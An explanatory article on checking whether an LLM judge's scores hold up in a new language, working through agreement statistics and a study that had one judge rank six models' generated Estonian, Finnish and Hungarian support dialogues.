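# Checking an LLM judge in a new language: generation consistency, small expert samples and judge-human ranking agreement

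## Why a judge must be checked again in each language, and how

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare the outputs of other language models in place of human raters. For example, a developer who wants to know which of six chatbots writes the best customer-service replies could pay people to rate a few hundred replies from each. An LLM judge can score the same replies in minutes at little cost, and the developer can then rank the chatbots by their average scores.

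Judges mostly work in one of two ways. In direct scoring, the judge receives a single output and instructions on what to look for, and returns a number or a label, such as 4 out of 5 for coherence or "safe". In pairwise comparison, it receives two outputs written for the same request and picks the better one or declares a tie. Each model's share of wins then determines its rank.

The evidence for trusting these verdicts comes largely from English. In *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey of judges used outside English, Doğruöz and colleagues (2026) trace the method to a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. In that study, judges such as GPT-4 matched human judgement on English chat answers more than 80% of the time. Zheng and colleagues also found that judges can favour an answer because of its position on the page, its length, or the fact that the judge wrote it.

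Even in English, agreement between LLM judges and humans varies by task and is not always near 80%. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human annotations on 20 datasets, nearly all of them in English. Its agreement scores are corrected for chance, so 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-4o scored 0.84 on one set of ordinary instruction-following examples and 0.05 on a set of dialogues. A good result on one task was a poor guide to results on others, and changing the language adds more uncertainty.

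### From English to other languages

How well a model handles a language depends partly on how much of that language was in its training data, and the amounts vary widely. English makes up about 41% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages widely used for training. Nyanja, spoken in Malawi and Zambia, makes up 0.0008%, according to *An Actionable Diagnosis of Multilingual, Multi-Agent Planning Failures* (2026).

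*Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators* (Chang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gave ten judges the same 500 items in each of seven languages and correlated their scores with the gold scores, the reference ratings that came with the data. Llama-3.1-70B's correlation fell from 0.71 in English to 0.49 in Telugu, while GPT-3.5's fell only from 0.75 to 0.70. The two judges were 0.04 apart in English but 0.22 apart in Telugu, a gap that the English results alone could not have predicted.

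The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer judges may show smaller drops. Each item also keeps the same gold score in every language, so a judge that marks down a clumsy translation is counted as wrong. Part of the Telugu drop may therefore come from the translations.

A judge's settings don't carry over reliably to a new language either. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, ran four open-weight judges over 27 languages and tried translating the judge's instructions from English into the language of the text. On the same texts, this raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 points on a five-point scale and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. For Yoruba, Aya Expanse's average fell by 2.16 points. Native speakers had verified only some of the translated prompts, so bad translation may explain some of the effect. Still, a developer who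 tuned the prompt on English data and then switched languages would not know whether the scores had risen or fallen.

Researchers often skip the new check all the same. Doğruöz and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers on computational linguistics. Some 650 papers matched keywords for language models and judging. Adding words such as "multilingual" and "low-resource" cut the list to 49, and reading those left 33 in which a language model really did evaluate outputs in a multilingual or low-resource setting. The 33 papers divide as follows:

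| How the paper checked its judge | Papers |
|---|---|
| Against human or gold labels, in at least one language | 23 |
| Only for consistency with itself | 2 |
| Not at all | 8 |

Fifteen of the 33 relied on a single family of judge models, and ten used nothing but GPT.

The figure of 23 out of 33 is less reassuring given which languages the labels were in. The survey's main example is a judge of dialogue coherence that Mendonca and colleagues built in 2024 for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese. They compared it with human ratings only on an English benchmark, because those labels already existed, although English was the language where a check was least needed.

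The survey's paper-by-paper annotations show more gaps in checking. One other paper had human labels in English only, three had them for just some of their languages, and three reported a pooled figure without naming the languages in it. That leaves 15 of the 33 with a documented check in every language they used. Of the eight papers with no check at all, three used judges for low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba. In another of the eight, Boughorbel and Hawasly translated an English benchmark into Arabic and cited the English agreement rate as their evidence that the judge worked.

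These proportions are rough because the sample is small and the search could find only papers with multilingual work mentioned in an English title or abstract. They also describe academic papers, and companies that use judges internally seldom publish what they checked.

Pooling results across languages can make a check with few cases per language look thorough. In *An Actionable Diagnosis of Multilingual, Multi-Agent Planning Failures*, five annotators confirmed an LLM judge's verdict in 104 of 117 cases (89%) across seven languages, ranging from English to Igbo. With only about 17 cases per language, the overall figure could hide a language in which the judge failed half the time. The annotators also saw the judge's verdict before giving their own, which tends to raise agreement.

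### The four steps

In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026), who work at the customer-service software company Zendesk, report an experiment in which one judge ranked the same six models differently in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian. This led them to propose a staged validation workflow, in which a judge must pass a sequence of checks, starting with the cheapest, before anyone relies on its scores in the target language (the one the developer means to use it in).

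1. Verify generation consistency with automatic metrics. The same models write texts in several languages from the same prompts and settings, and simple computed measures, such as variety of vocabulary or similarity of meaning, compare the results. *Are the texts alike enough that a change in the judge's scores must come from the judge?*
2. Collect a small expert sample in the target language, about 100 outputs labelled by competent speakers. *What do people who know the language make of these outputs, and do they agree with each other?*
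3. Test judge-human ranking agreement. *Does the judge put the models in the same order as the experts do?*
4. Calibrate if the correlations are weak, which means using the human labels to correct the judge's scores or to change how it scores. *Can the judge be repaired well enough to use?*

This approach is attractive because it needs few resources. The first step takes only computing time, so a team that finds problems there has spent nothing on annotators. The second requires a number of labels that a small language community can realistically supply.

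The proposal is only a few lines long and leaves much unspecified. Chung and Freienthal set no threshold below which a correlation counts as weak, and they do not say how to divide 100 labels among the models. With six models, an even split would give each only 16 or 17 labels.

The third step also differs from their own experiment, which measured cross-language ranking stability by comparing the judge's ranking in one language with its ranking in another. A judge can make the same ranking errors in every language, so a stable ranking may still be wrong. A correct ranking can also change between languages, since a model may write better Finnish than Estonian and a faithful judge should then move it in the ranking. Only a comparison with people who read the language can distinguish these cases, so the workflow depends mostly on steps two and three. Both use measures of agreement that are easy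 to misread.

### Agreement on single outputs

Item-level agreement is how often, or how closely, the judge and humans agree on individual outputs. For labels such as "coherent" and "incoherent", the simplest measure is the share of outputs on which they match. But two raters who both say "coherent" most of the time will often match by chance.

Kappa (κ) corrects for this. If p is the observed share of matches and e is the share that chance alone would produce, given how often each rater uses each label, then

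κ = (p − e) / (1 − e).

Suppose the judge and the expert agree on 84 of 100 dialogues. If each calls half the dialogues coherent, chance agreement is 0.50, and κ is (0.84 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.68. If each instead calls 90 of the 100 coherent and they still agree on 84, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and κ drops to 0.02 / 0.18 = 0.11.

By the bands that Chung and Freienthal use, the first judge's agreement is "substantial" (0.6 to 0.8) and the second's is "poor" (0.2 or less). The low value at least partly reflects a real problem, because the second judge and the expert agree on only two of the incoherent dialogues, which are the ones a developer would want to catch. But κ values from lopsided and balanced samples are not directly comparable. The κ used here is Cohen's kappa, which is for two raters; Fleiss' kappa handles more than two.

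Later papers often repeat a figure from Fu and Liu (2025). *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* gave judges parallel texts in up to 25 languages and found an average Fleiss' κ of about 0.3 between a judge's verdicts in different languages. The texts were reference answers, correct by design. Mehrabi and colleagues also scored reference texts. Because nearly all the scores were high, Fleiss' κ fell towards zero even though raw agreement stayed substantial. The 0.3 figure may therefore overstate how inconsistent those judges were across languages. It also doesn't directly measure their agreement with people.

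For graded scores, such as 1 to 5, researchers more often use Spearman's ρ. It replaces each score with its rank and correlates the two sets of ranks, so 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. It does not measure whether the judge is generous or harsh overall, so a judge that scores every reply one point too high can still have a ρ of 1. Its scores would be fine for ranking replies but unreliable with a fixed cutoff, such as "reject replies below 3".

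Both measures become less reliable when there is a ceiling effect, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to separate the models. In Chung and Freienthal's English dialogues, the six models' average coherence scores all fell between 2.90 and 2.99, where the practical maximum was 3. The judge read 100 dialogues per model, so lowering one dialogue's score by one point changes a model's average by 0.01. A ranking based on such small differences is likely to change if someone reruns the test, even if the judge is good.

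### Agreement on the order of the models

For the third step the usual measure is Kendall's τ, which works on pairs of models. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same model ahead, and discordant, a rank inversion, if they disagree. With no ties,

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs.

Suppose experts rank six hypothetical models A, B, C, D, E, F from best to worst, and the judge ranks them B, A, C, F, D, E. Six models make 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs. The judge reverses the experts' order for three pairs (A–B, D–F and E–F) and agrees with it for the other 12, so Kendall's τ is (12 − 3) / 15 = 0.60.

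With six models, each further inversion turns one concordant pair into a discordant one, which lowers τ by 2/15, or about 0.13. τ can't take values between these steps, so a reported change from 0.60 to 0.73 means that one pair of models changed places.

Spearman's ρ for the same two rankings is 0.77. ρ is usually higher than τ on the same data, so a threshold chosen for one does not apply to the other.

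To tell whether 0.60 is good, we can count exactly how often a judge that ordered the six models at random would do at least as well. There are 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 possible orderings. One has no inversions. Five have exactly one, because a single inversion can only come from swapping two neighbours, and six models in a row have five neighbouring pairs. Fourteen have two inversions, six from swapping two separate pairs of neighbours and eight from moving one model two places. The count then grows quickly.

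| Inversions | τ | Orderings (of 720) | Chance of this few or fewer | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 0.87 | 5 | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 0.73 | 14 | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 29 | 6.8% | 13.6% |
| 4 | 0.47 | 49 | 13.6% | 27.2% |

Only 20 of the 720 orderings have two or fewer inversions. A two-sided test also counts the 20 orderings closest to a full reversal, which doubles the probability to 5.6%. At the customary 5% level, a judge therefore passes only with zero or one inversion, and a judge with two narrowly fails even though it orders 13 of 15 pairs correctly.

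A one-sided test, which checks only whether agreement is better than chance, would pass a judge with two inversions. Using a one-sided test is defensible because nobody plans to use a judge that ranks models in reverse, but the team has to make that choice before seeing the result. The judge in the example fails either test.

A fairly good judge can fail this test, because six models are too few to distinguish it from luck. Passing rules out only the possibility that the judge's order is unrelated to the experts' order, so it does not show that the judge is good.

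A judge that can barely tell models apart can still pass that test if the models differ widely in quality. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), on the evaluation of search systems, warns that a large and varied set of systems can inflate the correlation even when the judge cannot separate the top contenders. Suppose three of six models are plainly good, three are plainly bad, and the judge can detect only that difference. Nine of the 15 pairs contain one good and one bad model, and the judge orders all nine correctly. It guesses on the other six and gets three right on average, so its expected τ is 0.60. About one time in seven (5 of 36 equally likely orderings), it will put at most one pair in the wrong order and pass the two-sided test. Its ranking would still not help a developer decide which of the three good models to buy.

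So a reported τ needs company: the number of models, and how far apart the human scores put them.

### A correct ranking from wrong verdicts

A judge can have high ranking agreement with experts but low item-level agreement. Suppose experts accept 80 of 100 answers from model A, 60 of 100 from B and 40 of 100 from C, and a judge gets 30% of verdicts wrong for every model, on good and bad answers alike. It accepts 56 of A's 80 good answers and 6 of its 20 bad ones, 62 in all. The same calculation gives 54 for B and 46 for C. The judge ranks the models in the same order as the experts, so τ is 1, even though it misjudged 90 of the 300 answers.

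The judge's average scores still rank the models in the right order because its errors affect every model alike. But the errors shrink the gaps between neighbouring models from 20 points to 8, so reliably detecting the same difference takes many more answers with the judge than with the experts.

*Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), from an annual machine translation conference, compared LLM judges with human ratings of open-ended answers by 16 models in ten languages. GPT-4.1 as judge put 95% of model pairs in the same order as people did (τ = 0.90). When comparing two answers to the same question, it matched the human verdict (better, worse or tied) only 57% of the time. Random guessing among the three verdicts would match a third of the time, so 57% is well above chance but far too low for sorting individual answers.

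The 95% also needs some discounting. On the seven-point human scale, the ten best models were within 0.26 points of each other, while the weakest trailed the leader by almost two points, so many of the pairs were easy. On a second task, summarising reviews, Kocmi and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 gave perfect scores to almost everything several of the models wrote, a ceiling effect produced by the judge.

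*From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) reports the same pattern for mathematics problems. Judges ranked models consistently, but even strong judges got up to a fifth of individual verdicts wrong. That error rate is acceptable for choosing between models, but a developer who wants the judge to block bad replies before customers see them should look at item-level agreement rather than ranking agreement.

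A judge can also be accurate on individual answers but rank the models wrongly. This failure gets less attention than the opposite one and is worse for anyone who relies on rankings. Suppose experts accept 80 of 100 answers from model A and 75 of 100 from model B. The judge agrees with them on every answer from A and on 90 of the answers from B, but it accepts ten answers from B that the experts rejected. Its item-level accuracy is 95%, yet it puts B ahead by 85 to 80. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a 2025 result showing that bias in a judge can disturb a ranking even when its accuracy is high. A single accuracy figure cannot show whether the errors affect all models alike, which is what matters for the ranking.

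A new language can introduce judging errors that affect some models more than others. Chung and Freienthal's Estonian annotators complained of phrases that read as if translated from English. A judge that misses this fault will overrate the model that commits it most, and testing the judge on English text would not reveal the problem.

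## Generating comparable dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian

The workflow's first step deals only with the texts, before any judge or annotator reads them. If each of six models writes equally well in two languages but the judge ranks the models differently in each language, the difference must come from the judge. Chung and Freienthal tried to create this situation through controlled generation, in which the same models wrote customer-support dialogues from the same prompt template and only the language changed.

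The study used Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, three related languages that use word endings for much of what English expresses with separate words. Finnish is closely related to Estonian, and Hungarian is distantly related to both. If a judge's ranking changes between related languages, it is unlikely to stay stable across unrelated ones. English served as an anchor because it is a different type of language and models are trained on far more of it.

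### The dialogues

Each prompt is written in English and instructs a model to write a complete conversation between a customer and the support agents of a company called Klaus. It specifies the conversation's language and random values for six details.

| Detail | Options |
|---|---|
| Industry | 49, from pet retail to coatings manufacturing |
| Customer's problem | 20, such as tracking a refund or changing an order |
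| Channel | Email or chat |
| Agent type | Human or bot |
| Agent experience | Junior or senior |
| Length | 4, 8, 12 or 16 messages |

Every option is equally likely except for length, where 40% of conversations have four messages, 10% have sixteen, and the average is eight. The study produced 10,000 dialogues per language, 40,000 in all. The six models were GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mixtral 8x7B and Command-R. All date from mid-2025 or earlier, so newer models may write these languages better.

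A model wrote both sides of each conversation in one go, because Chung and Freienthal wanted the judge to rate whether a whole conversation hangs together. Random details lead to some odd scenarios, such as an energy producer's customer wanting to change a shipping address. These should turn up equally often in every language, so they don't favour any one language.

However, drawing the details from the same distributions guarantees less comparability than using the same prompts. The lists allow 49 × 20 = 980 combinations of industry and problem, and the judge evaluated only 100 dialogues per model in each language. If each language had its own random draw, only about one in ten of a model's Estonian dialogues would have a Finnish counterpart with the same industry and problem. A model could then get harder scenarios in one language by chance. Reusing each draw in every language removes that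 risk with no extra work.

### Variety of vocabulary

The type-token ratio (TTR) is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The order is late, so cancel the order" has eight words, six of them different, so its TTR is 6/8 = 0.75. A higher value means a more varied vocabulary.

Inflection distorts this count. The Estonian word for "order" is *tellimus*, but it appears as *tellimuse* in one of the study's sample dialogues, where a customer had to cancel an order. A simple count treats these as two words, while English uses "order" for both. Chung and Freienthal therefore lemmatised the text, using software to reduce every word to its base form, so that both forms count as *tellimus*. They used EstNLTK for Estonian and Stanza for Finnish and Hungarian, and filtered out very common words with a separate list for each language.

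TTR also falls as a text gets longer, because long texts reuse words. Oh and Pellegrino tested several such measures on 47 languages and found that traditional ones like TTR vary more with the size and content of the text sample than newer ones do. The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) deals with length by calculating the ratio in a fixed-size window, sliding the window along one word at a time, and averaging the results.

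For example, the text "order late order cancel late refund" has three four-word windows, which contain 3, 3 and 4 different words. Its MATTR is (3/4 + 3/4 + 4/4) / 3 = 0.83, and its plain TTR is 4/6 = 0.67.

The study used a 100-word window to calculate MATTR. If a four-message conversation has fewer than 100 words left after filtering, there is only one window and MATTR equals TTR. This probably happened with Mixtral, whose MATTR and TTR have the same means and standard deviations in each of the three languages. Mixtral has the highest MATTR in Finnish and Hungarian, possibly in part because it wrote short dialogues.

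A varied vocabulary doesn't necessarily mean good writing either. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey of automatic metrics, warns that increasing diversity can reduce quality. Invented words also count towards diversity, and the Estonian annotators found some dialogues unintelligible because of them.

### Repetition between dialogues

TTR and MATTR measure variety within a single dialogue. Self-BLEU, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in *Texygen* (2018), measures how much a model repeats itself across texts. It is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many of a text's words and short word sequences also appear in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each of a model's texts using all its other texts as references, then averages the results, so a lower value means more variety.

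Here is a small version that uses only single words and pairs of words, for three replies:

- "your order is late"
- "your order is ready"
- "please check the address"

Three of the four words in the first reply appear in another reply, and so do two of its three word pairs. BLEU is the square root of the product of these two shares, √(3/4 × 2/3) = 0.71. The second reply also scores 0.71 and the third scores 0, so self-BLEU is (0.71 + 0.71 + 0) / 3 = 0.47. The study used sequences of up to four words, with an adjustment so that a text with no matching four-word sequence doesn't automatically score zero. It reported separate values for the agent's and the customer's messages.

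Self-BLEU values are comparable only between sets of the same size, because each text in a larger set has more chances of a match. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) handled unequal sets by averaging over 100 random subsets of equal size. The values also depend on the kind of text, so support dialogues can't be judged against the scores of 0.58 to 0.85 that the six text generators in *Texygen* received on the four-word version.

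### Similarity of meaning

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, calculated by multiplying them number by number, adding up the products, and dividing by both lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their cosine is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), it is 0.

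Chung and Freienthal embedded the dialogues with multilingual-e5-large-instruct. *Multilingual E5 Text Embeddings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how this family of models was trained on about a billion pairs of related texts, including translations. Chung and Freienthal then averaged the cosines between dialogues that the same LLM had written in the same language. For example, if three of Claude's Estonian dialogues gave pairwise cosines of 0.95, 0.92 and 0.89, the score would be 0.92.

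The study's appendix wrongly describes lower scores on this scale as indicating more similar dialogues. A higher cosine means greater similarity, and the published values of around 0.9 make sense only as cosines. Each model's dialogues therefore resemble one another closely.

### The published values

The table gives the averages that Chung and Freienthal report, in the order Estonian / Finnish / Hungarian. Self-BLEU is for full conversations. They published no such values for English, so the English anchor appears only in the judge's results.

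| Model | TTR | MATTR | Self-BLEU | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.80 / 0.63 / 0.64 | 0.81 / 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.10 / 0.19 / 0.22 | 0.93 / 0.92 / 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.73 / 0.59 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.68 / 0.72 | 0.12 / 0.19 / 0.26 | 0.92 / 0.92 / 0.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.67 / 0.52 / 0.55 | 0.67 / 0.55 / 0.59 | 0.14 / 0.30 / 0.35 | 0.94 / 0.93 / 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 / 0.42 / 0.45 | 0.48 / 0.45 / 0.49 | 0.05 / 0.24 / 0.29 | 0.93 / 0.93 / 0.93 |
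| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.80 / 0.70 / 0.76 | 0.80 / 0.70 / 0.76 | 0.07 / 0.21 / 0.23 | 0.91 / 0.91 / 0.90 |
| Command-R | 0.74 / 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.75 / 0.67 / 0.72 | 0.07 / 0.11 / 0.31 | 0.92 / 0.91 / 0.89 |

The similarity scores barely differ between languages, but the other metrics differ more. Averaged over the six models, MATTR is 0.72 in Estonian, 0.62 in Finnish and 0.67 in Hungarian. Self-BLEU is 0.09 in Estonian and 0.28 in Hungarian.

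Chung and Freienthal attribute these gaps to differences in how complex the languages' word forms are, not to the quality of the texts. But their method reduces words to base forms, which should remove most of the effect of inflection. Finnish and Hungarian are also at least as heavily inflected as Estonian, yet Estonian has the highest average variety. The gaps could come partly from the different software and lists of common words, or from real differences in the writing.

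Llama 3.1 8B's Estonian self-BLEU of 0.05 for full conversations looks odd. It is the lowest of any model's, yet the same model has the highest Estonian values for the agent's messages and for the customer's, both 0.43. It's hard to see how a model could repeat itself so much in each speaker's messages and hardly at all in the full conversations.

### Do the metrics rank the models alike?

The study is about rankings, so differences in level between languages would matter little if they affected all six models equally. The test that Chung and Freienthal apply to the judge can therefore be applied to the metrics too, by ranking the models on each metric's published averages and comparing the rankings between languages.

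Some models tie at two decimals. The usual correction for ties divides the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs by √(untied pairs in one ranking × untied pairs in the other). For MATTR in Estonian and Finnish, 13 pairs of models are concordant, one is discordant, and one is tied in Finnish, so Kendall's τ is (13 − 1) / √(15 × 14) = 0.83.

| Metric | Estonian–Finnish | Estonian–Hungarian | Finnish–Hungarian |
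|---|---|---|---|
| TTR | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| MATTR | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Similarity | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

Chung and Freienthal describe all these kinds of metric as stable across languages. Their introduction gives a τ of at least 0.76 for "surface metrics", but it isn't clear which metrics that figure covers. Only six of the twelve values here reach 0.76, and three of those are for similarity or MATTR rankings that involve ties or gaps of about 0.01 to 0.02.

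The models' self-BLEU rankings are nearly unrelated across languages. Command-R is the least repetitive of the six models in Finnish but the second most repetitive in Hungarian, after Llama 3.3 70B. Llama 3.1 8B is the least repetitive in Estonian but the second most repetitive in Finnish.

The judge's coherence rankings, like the self-BLEU rankings, were close to unrelated in some language pairs. The study treats this as a sign that the judge's understanding failed to transfer. But self-BLEU is a fixed formula, so a failure of understanding can't explain why its rankings changed. The lemmatisation software could affect the scores, but probably in much the same way for all six models. The self-BLEU rankings more likely changed because the models' texts differ from language to language, even under controlled generation.

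### Are the texts equivalent?

Chung and Freienthal conclude that the dialogues are semantically equivalent and comparable in content quality, mainly because the similarity scores fall within a narrow range, 0.89 to 0.94, across all models and languages.

The scores can't support this, because none of them compares texts across languages. A model could write only about refunds in Estonian and only about deliveries in Finnish and still score 0.93 in both, since each set would be uniform.

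The values are also less impressive than they look. The embedding model's documentation, reproduced in Socket's *multilingual e5 large instruct*, describes cosines of around 0.7 to 1.0 as normal and says that only their relative order matters. This is a result of how the models learn, and tests of close relatives show how high the floor can be:

- Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, found an average cosine of 0.71 between random pairs of short texts with multilingual-E5-large, the version without instruction training.
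- Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, tested the smaller English model E5-base on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. With this model, 83% of the pairs had a cosine of at least 0.8, although people rated only about a quarter of them that similar. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A score of 0.9 is therefore unremarkable for customer support dialogues that all involve the same company and open with similar greetings. If the usable range is only about 0.3 wide, the gap between 0.89 and 0.94 covers a sixth of it.

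Long dialogues may also be cut off before they are scored. Hugging Face's *Multilingual-E5-base*, the documentation for a smaller version of the model, states that the smaller version cuts texts off after 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). If the larger model did the same here, the scores for many 12- and 16-message dialogues would leave out their endings, where there is the most earlier text to contradict.

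Even a perfect measure of shared content would not measure quality. The annotators' examples of incoherence include a customer who wants to return an item that hasn't arrived yet. Such a dialogue has the same topic and nearly the same words as a sensible one, so their embeddings will probably be close.

Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026), in *ALEE*, tested how well embedding models detect small changes of this sort. They altered one aspect of an English text's meaning, for example by swapping who did what to whom, and checked whether the models placed a translation of the original closer to the original than to the altered text. The model that Chung and Freienthal used was among the best, but no model passed every case. In one test set, average performance was 16% lower on paragraphs with one changed sentence than on single sentences, and support dialogues are often longer than those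 paragraphs.

### What controlled generation controls

The judge's average score for a model in a given language has two parts:

score = true quality of the model's dialogues in that language + the judge's error on them.

Controlled generation keeps the task the same across languages, but both the true quality of the dialogues and the judge's scoring can still vary, so a change in the models' ranking can come from either. Attributing the change to the judge requires showing that the ranking by true quality stayed the same. The automatic metrics can't show this for coherence, because none of them measures it.

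Chung and Freienthal acknowledge that the quality of the dialogues may vary with the models' skill in each language, and that they can't completely rule out differences in coherence that the metrics miss. In their limitations section, they call a failure of the judge only "the more likely explanation", but in their abstract they attribute the inconsistencies to the judge "rather than true model differences".

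The evidence better supports the cautious version, but even that version relies on the surface metrics ranking the models stably, and self-BLEU does not.

There are still good reasons to use generated dialogues. In real support data, Estonian and Finnish customers would ask about different products and problems, so a change in ranking would have even more possible causes. Generated dialogues remove many of these differences, and they are available for languages with little public data. The method can also flag a problem without human labels in each language. Chung and Freienthal present it as a negative check, arguing that a judge whose rankings are unstable under such favourable conditions will do worse on natural data.

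That prediction holds only if the judge caused the instability. Even if the models caused it, a developer who sees the rankings change between Estonian and Finnish should not assume that a ranking in one language applies to the other. The automatic metrics can also catch gross failures with little effort, such as a model that produces near-identical dialogues in one language.

### Stronger checks

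The easiest improvement is to use matched prompts, so that each Estonian dialogue has a Finnish counterpart written by the same model about the same problem. The cosine similarity between counterparts is then direct evidence of whether their content matches. The embedding model is reasonably suited to this, since Wang and colleagues report that it scored 83.8 out of 100 on a test of matching sentences with their translations across 112 languages.

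*Evaluating Multilingual and Code-Switched Alignment in LLMs via Synthetic Natural Language Inference* (2025) measured the cosine similarity between English sentences and their translations. The averages ranged from 0.81 for Arabic to 0.91 for French. The paper argued that differences in the tested models' accuracy were therefore more likely to come from the models than from bad translations.

Such figures need a baseline, because unrelated texts can score high too. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) provides one for Finnish and English by comparing each Finnish sentence with 50 random English ones, as well as with its translation.

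Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, add an upper limit. They asked six models the same questions in seven languages and compared the written reasoning. For each pair of languages, they measured a floor, the average cosine between sentences from answers to different questions, and a ceiling based on sentences and their translations. They then rescaled each cosine:

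rescaled similarity = (cosine − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

With a floor of 0.84 and a ceiling of 0.95, for instance, a cosine of 0.90 becomes (0.90 − 0.84) / (0.95 − 0.84) ≈ 0.55. Matched dialogues with that score would be only about halfway between unrelated texts and translations, although a reader could take the raw 0.90 to mean they were nearly identical.

Sun and colleagues also found that comparing whole texts hides differences. When they matched the answers step by step, more than half of the pairs in the top quarter for whole-text similarity were outside the top quarter for step-by-step similarity. In blind tests, bilingual annotators' judgements agreed with the step-by-step measure. The equivalent for support dialogues would be a message-by-message comparison.

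Another of their controls compared two English answers to paraphrases of the same question. These answers were more alike than an English answer and its counterpart in another language, and the gap shows how much of the difference comes from changing language. A team could easily copy this control by having each model write two Estonian dialogues from the same prompt and using their similarity as the baseline for the Estonian–Finnish pairs.

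These checks test whether the dialogues have the same content, but provide little evidence of whether they are equally good. Human-written parallel texts, such as professional translations, vary much less in quality between languages, so they can show whether a judge scores the same text differently in two languages. They can't show how the six models should rank, because the models didn't write them.

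Human labels in at least two of the languages are needed to check whether the annotators' ranking of the models changes along with the judge's. Chung and Freienthal had labels only in Estonian, so they could not check this. The two groups of annotators would not need to be equally strict, because only their rankings matter.

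## How the judge ranked the same six models in three languages

Chung and Freienthal had OpenAI's gpt-5-mini judge 100 dialogues per model in each language. They prompted it zero-shot, meaning the instructions described the criteria but included no scored examples. The instructions were in English, whatever the language of the dialogue.

| Criterion | Scale | What the top score requires |
|---|---|---|
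| Grammar | 0–4 | No mistakes |
| Readability | 0–4 | Very easy to read, with a natural flow |
| Fluency | 0–3 | Could pass as the work of fluent native speakers |
| Coherence | 0–3 | Completely logical questions and answers in a realistic business scenario |

In a separate task, the judge read each dialogue and guessed five of the settings used to generate it: the industry, the customer's problem, the channel, and the agent's type and experience. The share of correct guesses is meant to measure how well a model followed its instructions.

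Chung and Freienthal treat grammar, readability and fluency as surface criteria, and coherence and setting recovery as "pragmatic" ones, which require following the whole conversation. Their main finding is that the judge's rankings were stable across languages on the surface criteria but unstable on the pragmatic ones.

The two groups overlap somewhat. The readability instructions also mention overall coherence, and the coherence instructions include whether the scenario is realistic. Since the random settings produce some odd scenarios, a model can lose coherence points even when the conversation is logical.

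### The surface scores

The table gives the judge's average scores in the order Estonian / Finnish / Hungarian.

| Model | Grammar | Readability | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 3.17 / 3.51 / 3.57 | 3.63 / 3.86 / 3.85 | 2.35 / 2.56 / 2.66 | 2.99 / 2.97 / 2.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.04 / 3.18 / 3.19 | 3.63 / 3.81 / 3.78 | 2.29 / 2.45 / 2.47 | 2.98 / 2.99 / 2.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.39 / 3.03 / 3.04 | 2.92 / 3.44 / 3.43 | 1.92 / 2.22 / 2.18 | 2.93 / 2.89 / 2.94 |
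| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.63 / 2.32 / 2.36 | 1.99 / 2.77 / 2.70 | 1.17 / 1.82 / 1.78 | 2.72 / 2.81 / 2.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.61 / 2.22 / 2.23 | 1.87 / 2.66 / 2.65 | 1.06 / 1.81 / 1.75 | 2.34 / 2.62 / 2.63 |
| Command-R | 1.50 / 1.61 / 1.65 | 1.81 / 2.01 / 2.04 | 1.04 / 1.13 / 1.16 | 2.56 / 2.64 / 2.57 |

The judge ranks the six models in the order shown for grammar and fluency in all three languages. The readability ranking is the same, except that the top two models tie in Estonian. Kendall's τ between languages is therefore 0.97 for readability comparisons involving Estonian and 1.00 for all others.

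The published values are mostly a little lower, from 0.70 to 0.99. They may be bootstrap averages, because a single comparison of six models can't produce a τ of 0.99; the highest possible value below 1 is 0.97. A bootstrap repeatedly draws a new random sample from the original data, with repeats allowed, and redoes the calculation each time. Chung and Freienthal used 1,500 draws to put a 95% interval around each τ. Models with close scores can swap places between draws, which tends to lower the average.

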